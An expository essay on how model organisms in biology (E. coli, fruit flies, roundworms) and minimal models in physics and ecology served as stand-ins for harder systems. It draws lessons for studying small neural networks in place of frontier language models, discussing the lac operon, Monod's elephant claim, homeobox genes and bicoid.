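# Model organisms in biology and minimal models in physics as precedents for deep learning research

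## Stand-in systems: what they are and how a result is carried over

A stand-in system is a simpler system that researchers study to learn about a harder one, called the target. Researchers who want to understand large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to decide whether to use one. They can study a neural network small enough to analyse in full or retrain many times. Or they can analyse part of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time. Few people care about the small network for its own sake, so studying it is useful only if the results carry over, meaning that what is true of the small network is also true of the large one.

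For over a century, biologists and physicists have studied simple systems as stand-ins for others that are harder to study. Geneticists learned about heredity in general from fruit flies. Physicists worked out the hydrogen atom, which has one electron, before attempting atoms with more. They also study magnets through the Ising model, a lattice of points that each take one of two values and interact only with their immediate neighbours. Researchers who work on small networks often cite these precedents. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares networks simple enough to solve mathematically to the harmonic oscillator, the hydrogen atom and the Ising model, and takes the resemblance as a sign that a unifying theory of how networks learn is coming. Whether the precedents support that hope depends on why the simple systems worked where they did. Philosophers of biology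 disagree about whether a fruit fly is a model at all.

### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. A small research network may have a few hundred parameters, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

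Training is the process that sets the parameters. A loss function gives a single number for how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and a training algorithm repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers this number. In the simplest version, gradient descent, each step is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

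A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the piece that comes next. Most large language models are transformers, a design Google researchers published in 2017. At each position in the text, a transformer uses information from earlier positions, and it computes from the text how much weight to give each one.

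### Model organisms and minimal models

In biology, a model organism is a species that a community of researchers studies in depth, using shared stocks and tools and expecting the results to hold for other species. The practice is older than the name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the term spread with the genome projects of the 1990s, and a 1990 report on the Human Genome Project featured five species: the bacterium *E. coli*, baker's yeast, the fruit fly, a roundworm and the mouse. In 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, drew up an official list that eventually reached thirteen. By then, researchers had come to favor rats and mice over guinea pigs, which they had used to study epilepsy as early as 1899. An internal NIH study found that projects on model organisms won grants at a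 higher rate than applications in general.

A minimal model is a mathematical model that keeps only the few features that its maker thinks produce a phenomenon. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, uses the name "toy model" for much the same thing and gives the Ising model as a standard case. A case from ecology shows the reasoning in full, and Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* (2015), use it to show how theoretical modelling works. During the First World War fishing in the Adriatic all but stopped. Afterwards the marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona found, to his surprise, that predatory fish made up a larger share of the population than before. His father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, wrote down two equations for the number of prey, V, and of predators, P:

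dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey when nothing eats them, a is the rate at which predators catch them, b is the rate at which captured prey turn into new predators, and m is the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall out of step, around averages found by setting both equations to zero, which gives V = m/(ab) for the prey and P = r/a for the predators. Suppose that fishing boats remove a fixed fraction f of both kinds of fish per unit of time. The prey's growth rate drops to r − f and the predators' death rate rises to m + f, so the average number of prey rises to (m + f)/(ab) and the average number of predators falls to (r − f)/a. When fishing stops, the change reverses and predators become more numerous relative to prey, as D'Ancona had seen.

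Volterra assumed that the fish mix at random, that prey without predators would multiply forever, and that predators hunt one kind of prey. None of these assumptions is true of the Adriatic. He trusted the result anyway because he thought the equations captured the essential interaction, in which more predators slow the growth of the prey and more prey speed the growth of the predators.

### What a stand-in represents

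Volterra knew which feature of the fishery his equations had to share. With an organism this is less obvious, because a fly has thousands of features and nobody designed it to resemble anything. Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms* (2020), break the problem into two questions that apply to any stand-in: for which other systems does it stand, and with respect to which features? They call the answer to the first its representational scope. (Their name for the second is "representational target", which is unfortunate here, where the target is the harder system as a whole.)

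The range of systems a stand-in represents and the range of features it is used to study can vary independently. Biologists use red-eared terrapins to study how turtles develop shells, so both ranges are narrow. Dogs are awkward for genetics because they have a large genome and breed slowly, but they are good for studying behaviour or disease. On Ankeny and Leonelli's account, model organisms differ from other stand-ins because both ranges are broad. Researchers apply results from the fly or the worm to a very wide range of species, often including humans, and they study the whole animal, from its genes to its development and evolution. A claim about a small neural network also needs to specify which networks and which features it covers. A finding about how fast the loss falls during training might hold for many kinds of network, while a finding about what one particular unit computes might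 hold for that network alone.

Scope also depends on what the stand-in is for. Bolker (2009), in *Exemplary and Surrogate Models*, distinguishes an exemplar, which represents a whole group, from a surrogate, which replaces one specific target that researchers cannot easily study. Developmental biologists use the zebrafish as an exemplar of vertebrates, while medical researchers use mice as surrogates for people. An exemplar has to be typical of its group. A surrogate has to respond to an intervention as the target would, at least in the processes under study, but it can be quite atypical in other ways. Ankeny and Leonelli object that the distinction does not sort model organisms cleanly because the same species often does both jobs, and Bolker herself counts rodents as both. The distinction is still just as useful for judging a particular inference. For example, good evidence that a small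 transformer is typical of transformers would not show that it reacts to some change in training as a given frontier model would.

Philosophers disagree about whether a model organism is itself a model. Ankeny and Leonelli hold that it is, and that it can represent other species because of how a research community has standardised and studied it. Levy and Currie think this confuses two kinds of inference. Volterra built a model and compared its known features with those of the fishery, whereas a geneticist who generalises from flies does something closer to sampling, extrapolating from a specimen to other members of a wider class. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, in *Representing with model organisms* (2025), try to reconcile the two views by separating a model from the object that carries it. Their example is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a hydraulic computer of the 1950s in which water flowing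 through pipes stood for money flowing through an economy. The pipes and pump become a model only when somebody interprets the water as money, and many features of the machine, such as the material of the pipes, are never part of that interpretation. They argue that a fly is likewise a carrier on which biologists build many models, each of which includes only some selected mechanism.

The disagreement is partly about a word, and Levy and Currie say that nothing of substance depends on how people use it. But the accounts do require different kinds of support. A researcher who treats the fly as a specimen has to show that it is representative of its class. Treating it as a carrier requires a separate argument for each mechanism, and success with one gives little support to the next. Small neural networks don't fit neatly into either category. A researcher builds one and chooses its size, data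 and training rule, much as Volterra chose his assumptions. But nobody stipulates what the network will have learned by the end of training, so researchers still have to examine it as they would a specimen.

### Why a result might carry over

Scientists have had three main grounds for expecting a result to hold beyond the system where they found it. The first is common descent. Related species tend to keep what they inherited from a shared ancestor, and the more basic a mechanism is, the less likely evolution is to have changed it. Levy and Currie give the example of the colossal squid, which lives too deep for anyone to measure its metabolism directly. The biologists Rosa and Seibel estimated it from smaller squid of the same family, found that the colossal squid needs far less food than other top predators in its waters, and concluded that it probably floats and waits for prey rather than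 chasing it. Neural networks share no evolutionary history with humans or animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this as an objection to using them as model organisms for human or animal minds, since it leaves unclear which systems the results should apply to.

The second ground is that both systems obey the same governing equations. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) points out that air, water, smoke and liquid helium can all count as the same kind of system under conditions where the Navier-Stokes equation, the standard equation of fluid flow, describes them. The third ground is universality, which means that physically different systems share the same critical exponents. These exponents are the powers with which quantities such as magnetisation vanish or diverge near a continuous phase transition. Universality would justify even a model that looks nothing like its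 target. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that minimal models explain because there is a reason why the details they leave out make no difference, and that the features they share with real systems do not provide the explanation.

Each ground is a reason to expect success in general, but a researcher with a particular result usually needs a more specific reason. Looking for one leads to a logical problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel named the extrapolator's circle. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, asks what justifies the extrapolation if nobody has checked the result in the target, and what the stand-in was for if somebody has. Physicists face the same problem when they use a cloud of cold atoms to simulate liquid helium. To show that the atoms can stand in for the helium, they would have to experiment on both in the same setting, but, as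 *How to engineer a quantum wavefunction* (2021) observes, the usual reason for the simulation is that the target is out of experimental reach in that setting.

Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at a few well-chosen stages of the process. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce on stored crops. In experiments they cause cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to them have more cancer, though that correlation could have some other cause, and a trial on people would be unethical. Toxicologists therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also produced a characteristic mutation in living rats, in which one pair of DNA bases replaced another, and the same mutation appeared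 in human cells in a dish. The rat is therefore the better stand-in for a person on this question. The comparison does not settle how strong the effect is in people because, as Trott notes, a difference between human cells in a dish and cells in living rats may be due to the setting rather than the species.

A rougher comparison is sometimes enough. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley did most of the experiments for their 1952 explanation of how a nerve impulse travels on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. Others had already shown that changes in sodium and potassium had similar effects on excitable tissue from frogs, crustaceans, mammalian hearts and even algae. Hodgkin and Huxley took this coarse similarity as evidence that the detailed mechanism was probably the same too. Levy and Currie call such evidence circumstantial, which seems fair, since different mechanisms could have produced similar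 responses to sodium and potassium.

The remaining option is to look for the result directly in the target. Molecular geneticists do this routinely when they find a DNA sequence in one species and search for it in another. Levy and Currie say that in such cases the first organism no longer acts as a stand-in and only guides the search. This option matters a good deal for neural networks because the target is unusually open to inspection. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* stresses that the essential ingredients of a deep learning system are explicit and measurable. Anyone who holds the parameters of a frontier model can read every one of them, while a physiologist has no comparable access to a person. However, the companies that train the most capable models generally keep the parameters private, and a researcher who has them must still recognise, among billions of numbers,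 a mechanism that was easy to see among the few hundred in a small model.

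## E. coli and Monod's claim about the elephant

In 1954 the French biologist Jacques Monod declared that anything true of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, must also be true of elephants. The two last shared an ancestor billions of years ago, so this was about as far as an inference from common descent could reach. Much of the inference was correct. Experiments on *E. coli* showed how cells copy DNA and how they use the information in a gene to make a protein, and the main findings hold for elephants too. Monod's most famous discovery, the switch by which *E. coli* turns genes on and off, applies to elephants much less well.

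### Two sayings about elephants

The Dutch microbiologist Albert Jan Kluyver had already compared the elephant to a bacterium in 1926: "From the elephant to butyric acid bacterium—it is all the same!" He was talking about metabolism. He and his associate Hendrick Donker argued that all cells break down food by the same kind of chemistry, in which enzymes pass hydrogen from one molecule to another. Comparisons of yeast with animal muscle supported this view. According to the biochemist Arthur Kornberg (1987), Eduard Büchner's discovery that yeast juice ferments sugar without living cells let biochemists identify the molecules involved, which proved to be nearly the same in both.

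Monod made his claim about E. coli and the elephant only a year after James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix, when nobody knew how a cell copied DNA or used it to make a protein. Taken literally, the claim is false, since an elephant's cells have nuclei and bacteria have none. Zimmer (2008) interprets it as a claim about the universal rules of molecular biology, such as those for DNA and proteins. On that reading, Monod was predicting that mechanisms nobody had yet found in either species would turn out to be the same in both.

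### What carried over

Watson and Crick's structure suggested that the two strands of DNA separate and each serves as a template for a new partner. But a cell might instead keep the old molecule whole and make an entirely new one, or scatter old and new pieces through both. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew *E. coli* for many generations on a heavy form of nitrogen, moved the bacteria to ordinary nitrogen, and spun their DNA in a salt solution that separated it by density. After one generation all the DNA was midway between heavy and light, which ruled out the old molecules staying whole. After two generations half the DNA was still at this middle density and half was light, whereas scattering would have given all of it a single density. Half-heavy molecules made up 2/2ⁿ of the total after n generations, as expected if the strands separate. J. Herbert Taylor and colleagues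 had seen a matching pattern in bean root chromosomes in 1957, so the result had support outside bacteria from the start.

The next problem was how a gene's information reaches the ribosomes, the particles that assemble proteins. Most biologists thought each gene built its own permanent ribosomes. François Jacob, Monod's collaborator at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, described the evidence against this in his 1965 Nobel lecture, *Genetics of the bacterial cell*. When a gene entered a bacterium that lacked it, the cell began making the protein at full speed with no detectable delay. Monica Riley then transferred DNA loaded with radioactive phosphorus, whose decay destroys genes. Cells stopped making the protein once the gene was destroyed, so the template for the protein had to be short-lived.

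In June 1960 Jacob, Meselson and Sydney Brenner looked for the molecule that carries information from genes to ribosomes, using bacteria infected with a virus. They reported in 1961 that RNA copied from the virus's genes attached to ribosomes the bacteria had made before the infection, and that these ribosomes then produced viral proteins. A ribosome can therefore make many different proteins, and the RNA, called messenger RNA, determines which one it makes. Human ribosomes work the same way, which is why a vaccine can consist of messenger RNA designed in a laboratory.

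Also in 1961, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei began to decipher the code that relates RNA to protein. RNA is built from four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid. Nirenberg and Matthaei broke open *E. coli* cells, added an artificial RNA containing only the base uracil, and supplied amino acids, varying which one was radioactive. The extract made chains of phenylalanine and almost nothing else. Since the code uses bases in groups of three, UUU must stand for phenylalanine. By 1966 biologists had assigned all 64 triplets, and a year later Richard Marshall, Thomas Caskey and Nirenberg reported that the triplets they tested had almost identical meanings in *E. coli*, a toad and a guinea pig.

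### The lac operon

*E. coli* makes the enzyme that digests lactose, the sugar in milk, only when lactose is available. *A faith in the coherence of the living world* (Buc, 2015) describes how Monod's group tested dozens of chemical relatives of lactose and found no correlation between how well the enzyme broke a compound down and how well that compound triggered the enzyme's production. Something other than the enzyme therefore had to be detecting the sugar. This undermined a common view in the 1950s that the sugar converted an inactive precursor into the working enzyme.

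The genes for using lactose lie side by side on the bacterial chromosome. One encodes β-galactosidase, which splits lactose, and another encodes a permease, which lets lactose into the cell. A third encodes an enzyme that isn't needed for digesting lactose. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA attaches in front of these genes, at the promoter. A short stretch of DNA called the operator lies next to the promoter. The operator and the genes it controls form an operon. A separate regulatory gene encodes a protein called the repressor.

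When there is no lactose, the repressor binds to the operator and blocks the copying enzyme, so the cell makes almost no messenger RNA from these genes. A little gets made anyway, so the cell has a few molecules of permease and β-galactosidase. When lactose appears, the permease lets some in, and β-galactosidase converts part of it into a related sugar that acts as the inducer. The inducer attaches to the repressor and changes its shape so that it can't bind to DNA (Madden, 2016, *Gene regulation in bacteria*). The copying enzyme can now produce one long messenger RNA covering all these genes, and ribosomes make all the proteins from it. Once the lactose runs out, the repressor binds to the operator again, and production soon stops because the messenger RNA is short-lived.

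Jacob and Monod inferred this without observing a repressor directly. With Arthur Pardee, they mated bacteria so that working copies of the regulatory gene and the β-galactosidase gene entered cells in which both were defective. The cells began making β-galactosidase at once without an inducer, but later made it only when one was present. The working regulatory gene had therefore made something that gradually built up and stopped production.

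Such a substance needs a site to act on, and damage to that site, called the operator, should also leave the genes permanently on. To tell the two kinds of damage apart, Jacob imagined a house with two doors, each with its own radio receiver, and two transmitters broadcasting a signal that keeps the doors shut. If one transmitter fails, the other still keeps both doors shut, but a broken receiver lets its own door open. Bacteria with two copies of the lactose genes should behave the same way. Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960), in *L'opéron*, reported mutants that matched the broken receiver: only the genes on the same piece of DNA as the damaged operator stayed on. In a later test, a deletion joined some of the lactose genes to an operon for making purines, which are components of DNA. Production of the lactose proteins stopped responding to lactose, and adding purines shut it off.

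In 1961 Jacob and Monod suggested that the repressor might be RNA. *What is true for E. coli is not true for the elephant* (Falk, 2009) notes that this guess was wrong. Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated the repressor in 1966 and found that it was a protein. Jacob and Monod's account of the circuit still held, because the genetic experiments had established what the repressor did regardless of what it was made of.

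### From the switch to the embryo

A person's liver cells and nerve cells have the same genes but make different proteins, and they stay different for life. Jacob and Monod thought that circuits like the one for lactose might explain this. According to *The "Genetic Program"* (Peluffo, 2015), their long 1961 paper applied its established conclusions strictly to bacteria and kept embryology and cancer for a short speculative passage at the end. They were bolder in *General Conclusions*, which closed a symposium at Cold Spring Harbor the same year and proposed five circuits, built from inhibitory parts, that were, in a phrase Buc quotes, "able to account in principle for any type of differentiation".

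The lac switch alone could not do this, since it turns off when the lactose is gone. But two operons could give a cell a memory if each produced a repressor of the other. In modern notation, with x and y for the amounts of the two repressors,

dx/dt = α/(1 + y²) − x

dy/dt = α/(1 + x²) − y

where α is the maximum rate of production, the last term in each equation is the loss of repressor over time, and the squares mean that repressor molecules act in pairs. The amounts stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero. If α is greater than 2, this happens in a balanced state with x = y, which is unstable, and in two stable states where x + y = α and xy = 1. For α = 10, one repressor settles at about 9.9 and the other at about 0.1. A brief signal can push a cell into either stable state, and the cell stays there after the signal ends. Timothy Gardner, Charles Cantor and James Collins built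 a switch of this kind in *E. coli* in 2000. So Monod and Jacob were right that inhibitory circuits can make genetically identical cells differ permanently. They had no evidence that embryos use them.

### Where the claim failed

The rule that cells control genes by repressing them failed first in *E. coli*. Ellis Englesberg had chosen the genes for using arabinose, another sugar, to test the operon theory. If their regulatory gene, C, made a repressor, bacteria without a working copy should produce the arabinose enzymes all the time. They produced none, even with arabinose present. In *Positive Control of Enzyme Synthesis by Gene C in the L-Arabinose System* (1965), Englesberg, Irr and colleagues concluded that the product of gene C turns the other arabinose genes on.

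According to Buc, Monod resisted the idea of positive control, at times harshly. One could still save the rule by supposing that the product of gene C worked by removing some undiscovered repressor, and genetic crosses alone could not easily exclude this. In 1971 Jack Greenblatt and Robert Schleif showed in a cell-free system that the protein itself turned the arabinose genes on. Buc thinks the early cases all happened to work by inhibition and that biologists mistook this coincidence for a rule for too long. In his Nobel lecture, given two months after Englesberg's paper appeared, Jacob still described operons as held in check by repressors, although he thought the copying of DNA was under positive control.

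Even the lac operon needs an activator, a protein that binds beside the promoter when glucose is scarce and helps the copying enzyme start. The genes are therefore fully on only if lactose is present and glucose is not. Monod had seen signs of this long before. In his doctoral thesis, defended in 1941, he reported that bacteria given certain pairs of sugars use up one, stop growing for a while and then start on the other. He attributed the pause to suppression of the enzymes for the second sugar. The biophysicist Leake has answered Monod's claim about the elephant by saying that what is true of *E. coli* is only sometimes true of other bacteria, let alone of elephants.

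The differences from *E. coli* are greater in animals. In 1977 groups led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts studied adenovirus, which infects human cells and uses their machinery. They let viral messenger RNA pair with the DNA it came from and looked at the result under an electron microscope. Loops of DNA stuck out that had no counterpart in the RNA, whereas in *E. coli* the two would normally have matched from end to end. The cell had copied the whole stretch of DNA into RNA, cut pieces out and joined up the rest, a process called splicing. Most human genes turned out to be split in the same way, and a cell can often make several proteins from one gene by joining different pieces.

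Animal genes also have a different default state from bacterial genes. Bacterial DNA is relatively accessible, so a gene with a good promoter tends to be on unless something blocks it. In animals and all other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei), DNA winds around proteins called histones to form chromatin, which hinders copying, and most genes need activators. *A Linear Framework for Time-Scale Separation in Nonlinear Biochemical Systems* notes that many of these activators can bind at enhancers, control sites that may be widely dispersed. One enhancer that mice and humans need for normal limbs is almost a million base pairs from its gene, whereas the main lac operator is right next to the promoter.

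Most animals do not group genes into operons. An animal ribosome usually starts near one end of the messenger RNA and makes only the first protein encoded there, so a messenger RNA encoding several proteins would be of little use. Animals coordinate scattered genes through shared activators, which bind to sites at each gene.

The bacterial switch can be made to work in animal cells. In 2001 Carolyn Cronin and colleagues gave mice the lac repressor and a pigment gene carrying lac operators, and could turn the pigment on by adding an inducer to the drinking water. Mice do not control their own genes this way, however. Something closer to Monod and Jacob's proposal occurs in developing blood cells, where the proteins GATA1 and PU.1 inhibit each other. But they do so largely by binding to each other, and biologists dispute whether this determines which type a cell becomes.

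### Is it the oldest machinery that carries over?

A natural explanation is that Monod was right about machinery inherited from the common ancestor of all life but wrong about controls that evolved later. *Does the Pachytene Checkpoint, a Feature of Meiosis, Filter Out Mistakes* notes that genes encode proteins in similar ways in bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes, but that many species differ less in their proteins than in when, where and how much of each they make. *The Cosmic Zoo* adds that eukaryotes evolved their more elaborate gene control after they split from bacteria but before complex multicellular life appeared.

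The explanation based on age fits most of the record, but not all of it. The main enzymes that copy DNA in bacteria are not closely related to the ones that copy it in animals, and may have evolved separately. Meselson and Stahl's result still holds in both, probably because copying each strand separately is the obvious way to duplicate a double helix. The genetic code is ancient, yet in 1979 Bart Barrell and colleagues found that human mitochondria, the compartments where cells release energy from food, use a slightly different one. In their code, the triplet UGA, which normally ends a protein, codes for the amino acid tryptophan.

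Mitochondria have their own DNA, which in humans encodes only 13 proteins. Changing the meaning of a triplet in the main genome would alter thousands of proteins and almost certainly kill the cell, but the same change in mitochondria would affect so few that the cell could survive. How much else depends on a mechanism therefore seems a better guide to whether it can change than its age is, although more usually depends on older mechanisms because later features build on earlier ones. A control site next to one gene can change with few consequences elsewhere.

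Some principles of regulation did carry over. Monod and his colleagues noticed that a molecule could switch off certain bacterial enzymes by binding far from the site where the enzyme did its work. They called this allostery. The lac repressor is an example, since the inducer binds at one place and changes how tightly the repressor binds DNA at another. In 1963 they had good evidence from five bacterial enzymes and went straight to mammalian proteins to see whether the idea held there. Buc judges that only two of the roughly dozen they examined gave precise insights. One was haemoglobin, in which Max Perutz had found that two marked points moved 20% closer together when the protein took up oxygen. Allostery turned out to be common in animals, though not always in the symmetrical form that Monod favoured.

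### Could anyone have known?

The argument from ancient machinery was hard to use in 1961 because biologists judge a mechanism to be ancient mainly by finding it in distantly related species. That requires studying the target species or a close relative, which is the extrapolator's circle again. The argument from dependence was easier to apply. Anyone who knew that the cell used a single code for all its proteins could see that changing the code would be disastrous, but there was no comparable reason to think that an elephant could not regulate its genes differently from E. coli.

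The choice of organism was also a reason for caution. Jacob said in his lecture that bacteria were convenient because a new gene showed its effects without the complications that cell differentiation causes in higher organisms. That same lack of differentiation made bacteria poorly suited to studying how differentiation works. Yeast would have been closer to an animal in the respects that mattered, because it has a nucleus and chromatin, but it was harder to work with at the time.

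Evidence from maize also seemed to support the extension. Barbara McClintock had found elements in maize that controlled nearby genes, and by 1951 she was proposing that such systems might explain differentiation. *Controlling systems and controlling legacies* recounts that she took an immense interest in Jacob and Monod's work and translated one of their papers into English. But her elements worked quite differently from a repressor, by moving around the chromosomes, and resembled it only in controlling other genes. The maize and bacterial systems together were therefore weaker evidence for a general mechanism than they seemed.

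A discrepancy in the amount of DNA was a better clue. In 1969 the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman scaled up from an estimate of 2,000 genes in *E. coli* and predicted that humans have 2 million. Humans have about 20,000 genes that encode proteins. The geneticist Friedrich Vogel had earlier reached a similarly large number, found it disturbing, and suggested that regulatory systems might take up much more DNA than the genes they regulate. He was right that most human DNA does not encode proteins, although much of it seems to have no regulatory function either.

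Nobody had grounds to predict split genes, and Vogel's suggestion did not say how the extra control would work. But biologists could have been more confident that the code applied to animals than that the operon did, and Jacob and Monod's own division between conclusions and speculation suggests that they were. Biologists also tested the code directly in a toad and a guinea pig within six years. They had no equally direct test for the operon until the 1970s, when new methods let them isolate and map individual animal genes.

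## The fruit fly and the roundworm

A bacterium has no embryo, so many biologists who wanted to know how genes build a body studied the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which geneticists had bred since about 1910, or *C. elegans*, a roundworm one millimetre long. Monod had claimed in advance that his bacterial results would hold for elephants, but the fly and worm geneticists did not claim that theirs would hold for people. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard (2022), in *Developmental genetics with model organisms*, recall that nobody had this in mind in the 1970s, because vertebrates look and develop so differently from flies and worms. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had written in 1963 that it was futile to look for the same genes in distantly related animals, but such animals turned out to share many of the genes that matter most in an embryo.

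### How the fly became an instrument

Thomas Hunt Morgan, a zoologist at Columbia University, first used the fruit fly in an experiment on evolution. According to *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics* (Kohler, 1999), he wanted to see whether intense selection would push a species into a period of rapid mutation. It didn't, but in 1910 he found a male with white eyes instead of red. Its offspring with red-eyed females all had red eyes. When he mated those offspring with each other, roughly three grandchildren had red eyes for every one with white, and all the white-eyed ones were male.

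Morgan had doubted that chromosomes carry genes, and this result changed his mind. A female fly has two X chromosomes, while a male has one, which he gets from his mother. If the eye-colour gene is on the X, each daughter of the white-eyed male carries one defective copy, hidden by a normal one. She passes it to half her sons, who have no second copy to hide it. William Castle at Harvard had already bred flies for years, probably in large enough numbers to produce mutants. But he was studying fertility and counted only pupae, so he never looked closely at many adults.

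Paired chromosomes exchange segments when a female makes eggs, and Morgan suggested that an exchange separates two genes more often the farther apart they are. Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in his laboratory, realised that these frequencies could serve as distances, and drew the first map in one night at the expense of his homework. In *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (1913) he calculated for each pair of genes

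distance = 100 × (offspring with a new combination) / (all offspring)

If genes lie in a line, short distances should add up to longer ones. A gene for body colour was 1.0 from the white-eye gene, which was 29.7 from a second eye-colour gene, so the first and third genes should have been 30.7 apart. Sturtevant counted 1,464 new combinations among 4,551 flies, which put them 32.2 apart. The sums were too high over longer stretches. The genes at the two ends of the map should have been 57.6 apart, but only about 38% of the flies had a new combination. Sturtevant realised that two exchanges between the same pair of genes restore the original combination, so the count misses them.

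Wild flies were poorly suited to such exact work because they carried so many hidden mutations that crosses seldom gave the ratios Mendel's theory predicted, and results varied with food, temperature and the place the flies came from. Calvin Bridges, another of Morgan's students, spent about ten years assembling chromosomes from different stocks until the crosses gave the predicted ratios. Kohler concludes that the aims of Mendelian genetics became part of the animal. Removing interference from other genes could not have made genes lie in a line, even though Bridges kept the flies that agreed with the theory. In 1915 J. B. S. Haldane and colleagues reported that two genes in mice also tended to be inherited together.

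Every large cross produced new mutants, and mapping them required more large crosses. Morgan's group soon had more mutants than it could study. It sent them free to any qualified researcher who asked, including mutants it had not yet published, and expected recipients to share their own stocks and disclose their plans. Morgan claimed no special virtue for this: "Drosophila is like the air we breathe—there is enough for all." The exchange also helped persuade sceptics, who could repeat the experiments with the same flies.

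Genes lie in a line on chromosomes in people as well, and red-green colour blindness passes through human families much as white eyes pass through flies. Sex determination, however, works differently in flies and humans. Bridges found that a fly's sex depends on the ratio of its X chromosomes to its other chromosomes, so a fly with two Xs and a Y is female. Many geneticists assumed the same of humans until 1959, when researchers found that people with two Xs and a Y are male. In mammals, a gene on the Y starts male development. Biologists identified this gene in 1990 and named it *Sry*.

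### Genes that build a fly

By the late 1970s geneticists had hundreds of fruit fly mutants with odd wings or eyes, but few with mutations that affected the embryo. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus, in Heidelberg, set out to find the genes that shape the embryo without guessing what they would be. They gave male flies a chemical that causes mutations and bred a family from each, in which brothers and sisters carried the same mutation. When these siblings mated, about a quarter of their embryos had two defective copies of the gene. Many died before hatching, but they had already formed a skin with rows of tiny hooks, whose pattern showed which part of the body was missing.

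In 1980 Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus reported 15 genes that affect how the fruit fly embryo divides into segments. Mutations in some of these genes removed a block of neighbouring segments. Mutations in others removed parts of every second segment, or replaced part of each segment with a mirror image of the rest. This work was part of a larger series of screens that produced about 600 mutants in 120 genes, under 1% of the fly's genes.

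The first sign that animals other than insects have such genes came in 1984. Biologists had long known of flies with legs where their antennae should be. Walter Gehring's group in Basel and, independently, Matthew Scott and Amy Weiner in Indiana found that the gene responsible shares a stretch of about 180 bases, the homeobox, with other genes that control the identity of body parts. The homeobox encodes the part of the protein that attaches to DNA. Single strands of DNA stick to strands with a matching sequence, so Gehring's group could use the fly homeobox as a probe on DNA from other animals. The group found matches in frogs, mice and humans. The extrapolator's circle caused little trouble here because the fly gene gave biologists an easy way to check other animals directly.

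Genes with similar sequences can do different jobs in different species. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Gehring tested whether this was so for a gene that flies need to form eyes. The mouse version is *Pax6*, and people with one defective copy typically lack most of the iris. The group switched on the fly gene in tissue that would normally become legs, wings or antennae, and eyes grew there. The mouse gene also produced extra eyes, but they were compound eyes like any fly's, so the mouse gene had triggered eye formation while the fly's own genes determined the kind of eye. Gehring argued that all animal eyes descend from one ancestral eye. Other biologists thought the shared ancestor might have used the gene only for simple light-sensitive cells, or to mark out part of the head, and the experiment could not rule that out.

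The fruit fly gene *Toll* became famous for its role in development, but its role in immunity carried over to mammals. Nüsslein-Volhard's group knew it as a gene that a mother must supply for her embryo to develop a belly side. In 1991 researchers noticed that the inner part of the Toll protein resembled a human receptor involved in inflammation. Bruno Lemaitre, Jules Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 1996 that adult flies with defective *Toll* die of fungal infections. The next year Ruslan Medzhitov and Charles Janeway's group found a related human gene and showed that an active form of its protein switches on immune genes. In 1998 Bruce Beutler's group found that some mice fail to respond to a bacterial toxin because their version of this gene is defective. The match between fly and mammal is only partial, since mammals do not use the gene to determine which side is the belly. The receptors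 also work differently. The mammalian one binds the bacterial toxin with the help of a partner protein, whereas the fly's responds to a protein that the fly itself makes.

The segmentation genes have a similar history. The gene *hedgehog*, one of the 15 from 1980, has relatives that pattern the limbs and spinal cord of vertebrates. A drug approved in 2012 treats a skin cancer by blocking the signals these relatives control. But vertebrates form the segments of their spine differently, one after another as the embryo lengthens. The fly was generally a better guide to which genes and signals embryos use than to what they use them for.

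### The case of *bicoid*

If a mother lacks working *bicoid*, her embryos develop without a head or thorax. She normally places messenger RNA from this gene at the front of the egg. The embryo makes Bicoid protein there, and the protein spreads backwards and gradually breaks down. If it diffuses at rate D and decays at rate k, its steady concentration c at distance x from the front satisfies

D d²c/dx² = kc

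so c = c₀e^(−x/λ), with λ = √(D/k)

where c₀ is the concentration at the front. A gene that needs at least a concentration θ of Bicoid will be on as far back as x = λ ln(c₀/θ). Doubling the amount of Bicoid should therefore move this boundary back by λ ln 2. Since λ is about 100 micrometres and the embryo about 500 long, that is roughly 14% of its length. When Wolfgang Driever and Nüsslein-Volhard gave mothers extra copies of the gene in 1988, the boundaries did move back, although later measurements found a smaller shift than this simple model predicts.

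*Bicoid* was the first clear case of a morphogen, a substance whose concentration tells cells what to become, and textbooks made it the standard example. But biologists did not find the gene in beetles, wasps or mosquitoes. It exists only in one group of flies, where it arose from a duplicate of an older gene. Wasps and midges use other genes to mark the front of the egg.

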